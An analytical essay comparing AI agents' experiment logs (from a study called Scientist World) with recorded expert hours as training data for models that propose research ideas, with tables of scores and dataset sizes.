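AI agents leave much more complete records of their work than scientists do. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 AI papers that agents have turned into runnable research tasks. Other agents try to beat each paper's method. The records of their attempts cover about 6,400 hours and include every revision, experiment and failure. An average attempt lasts 5.4 hours and includes 25 experiments. These hours include waiting for experiments to finish, so they are not equivalent to hours of expert speech.

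Lu and colleagues used these records to train a small model to propose ideas. The model first imitated 1,000 examples of agents' reasoning and final ideas, with made-up results removed. It then learned from 1,500 ideas, with rewards based only on measured results. To test it, the team had a stronger model carry out one idea from each training stage for ten new papers. A score of 0 means the idea matched the paper's own method, and 100 is roughly the size of a typical change by a leading model.

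| Stage | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41 | 51 |
| After imitation | 84 | 63 |
| After learning from results | 106 | 90 |

With only ten ideas per stage, the exact figures are unreliable, especially for imitation, which raised the median much more than the mean. Still, this is stronger evidence of better research ideas than any of the preference-based studies provides, because someone ran the experiments.

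Agents' records therefore look like better training data than experts' recordings for choosing experiments on a fixed problem. They are easier to collect in bulk, and each idea comes with a measured result. But Lu and colleagues selected papers that reported an improved method and were cheap to reproduce, and they gave the agents the problem and the measure of success. An agent therefore cannot learn from these records which problem is worth a year's work, or whether to trust a result that has no score.

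Expert time would be better spent on those gaps. Experts could also comment on the agents' records, for example by marking where an agent should have distrusted a result. This would produce many judgments per hour, which the developer could turn into rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one study in which combining rubrics with checkable rewards worked better than either alone.

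### What 100 or 1,000 recorded hours would provide

At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains about 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens, so a hundred hours would give about 1.2 million tokens. Real sessions would give less because people fall silent when they think hard. The number of decisions matters more than the number of tokens, and an hour of research may contain only one or two decisions worth keeping.

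| Source | Amount of training data |
|---|---|
| 100 recorded hours | 1.2 million tokens, 100–200 decisions |
| 1,000 recorded hours | 12 million tokens, 1,000–2,000 decisions |
| Ye and colleagues (LIMO) | 817 problems with solutions |
| Muennighoff and colleagues (s1) | 1,000 examples, 4.7 million tokens |
| Gu and colleagues (TIGER) | 2,000 ratings per researcher |
| Lu and colleagues (Scientist World) | 1,000 examples and 1,500 scored ideas |
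| Goel and colleagues | 6,872 research goals with rubrics, in machine learning |
| Tong and colleagues | 720,341 pairs |

About 390 hours of speech would contain as many words as the s1 dataset, and a large laboratory could record that much. But Muennighoff and colleagues kept only one question in 59, and 1,000 questions chosen at random from the same collection worked much worse. A laboratory that was equally selective would need to record roughly 30,000 to 60,000 hours to end up with 1,000 decisions.

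Ratings produce more training data per hour. If a researcher spent two minutes on each idea, 2,000 ratings would take about 67 hours. The careful comparisons in TASTE took about an hour per pair and the experts still often disagreed, so quick ratings would probably be less reliable.

With 100 hours of recordings, a developer should probably not try to train a model to imitate the experts. The 100 to 200 decisions in those recordings could instead supply rubrics, with some held back as tests. With 1,000 hours, imitation would be worth an experiment, provided the developer compares the resulting model with one trained on the same amount of agents' records.
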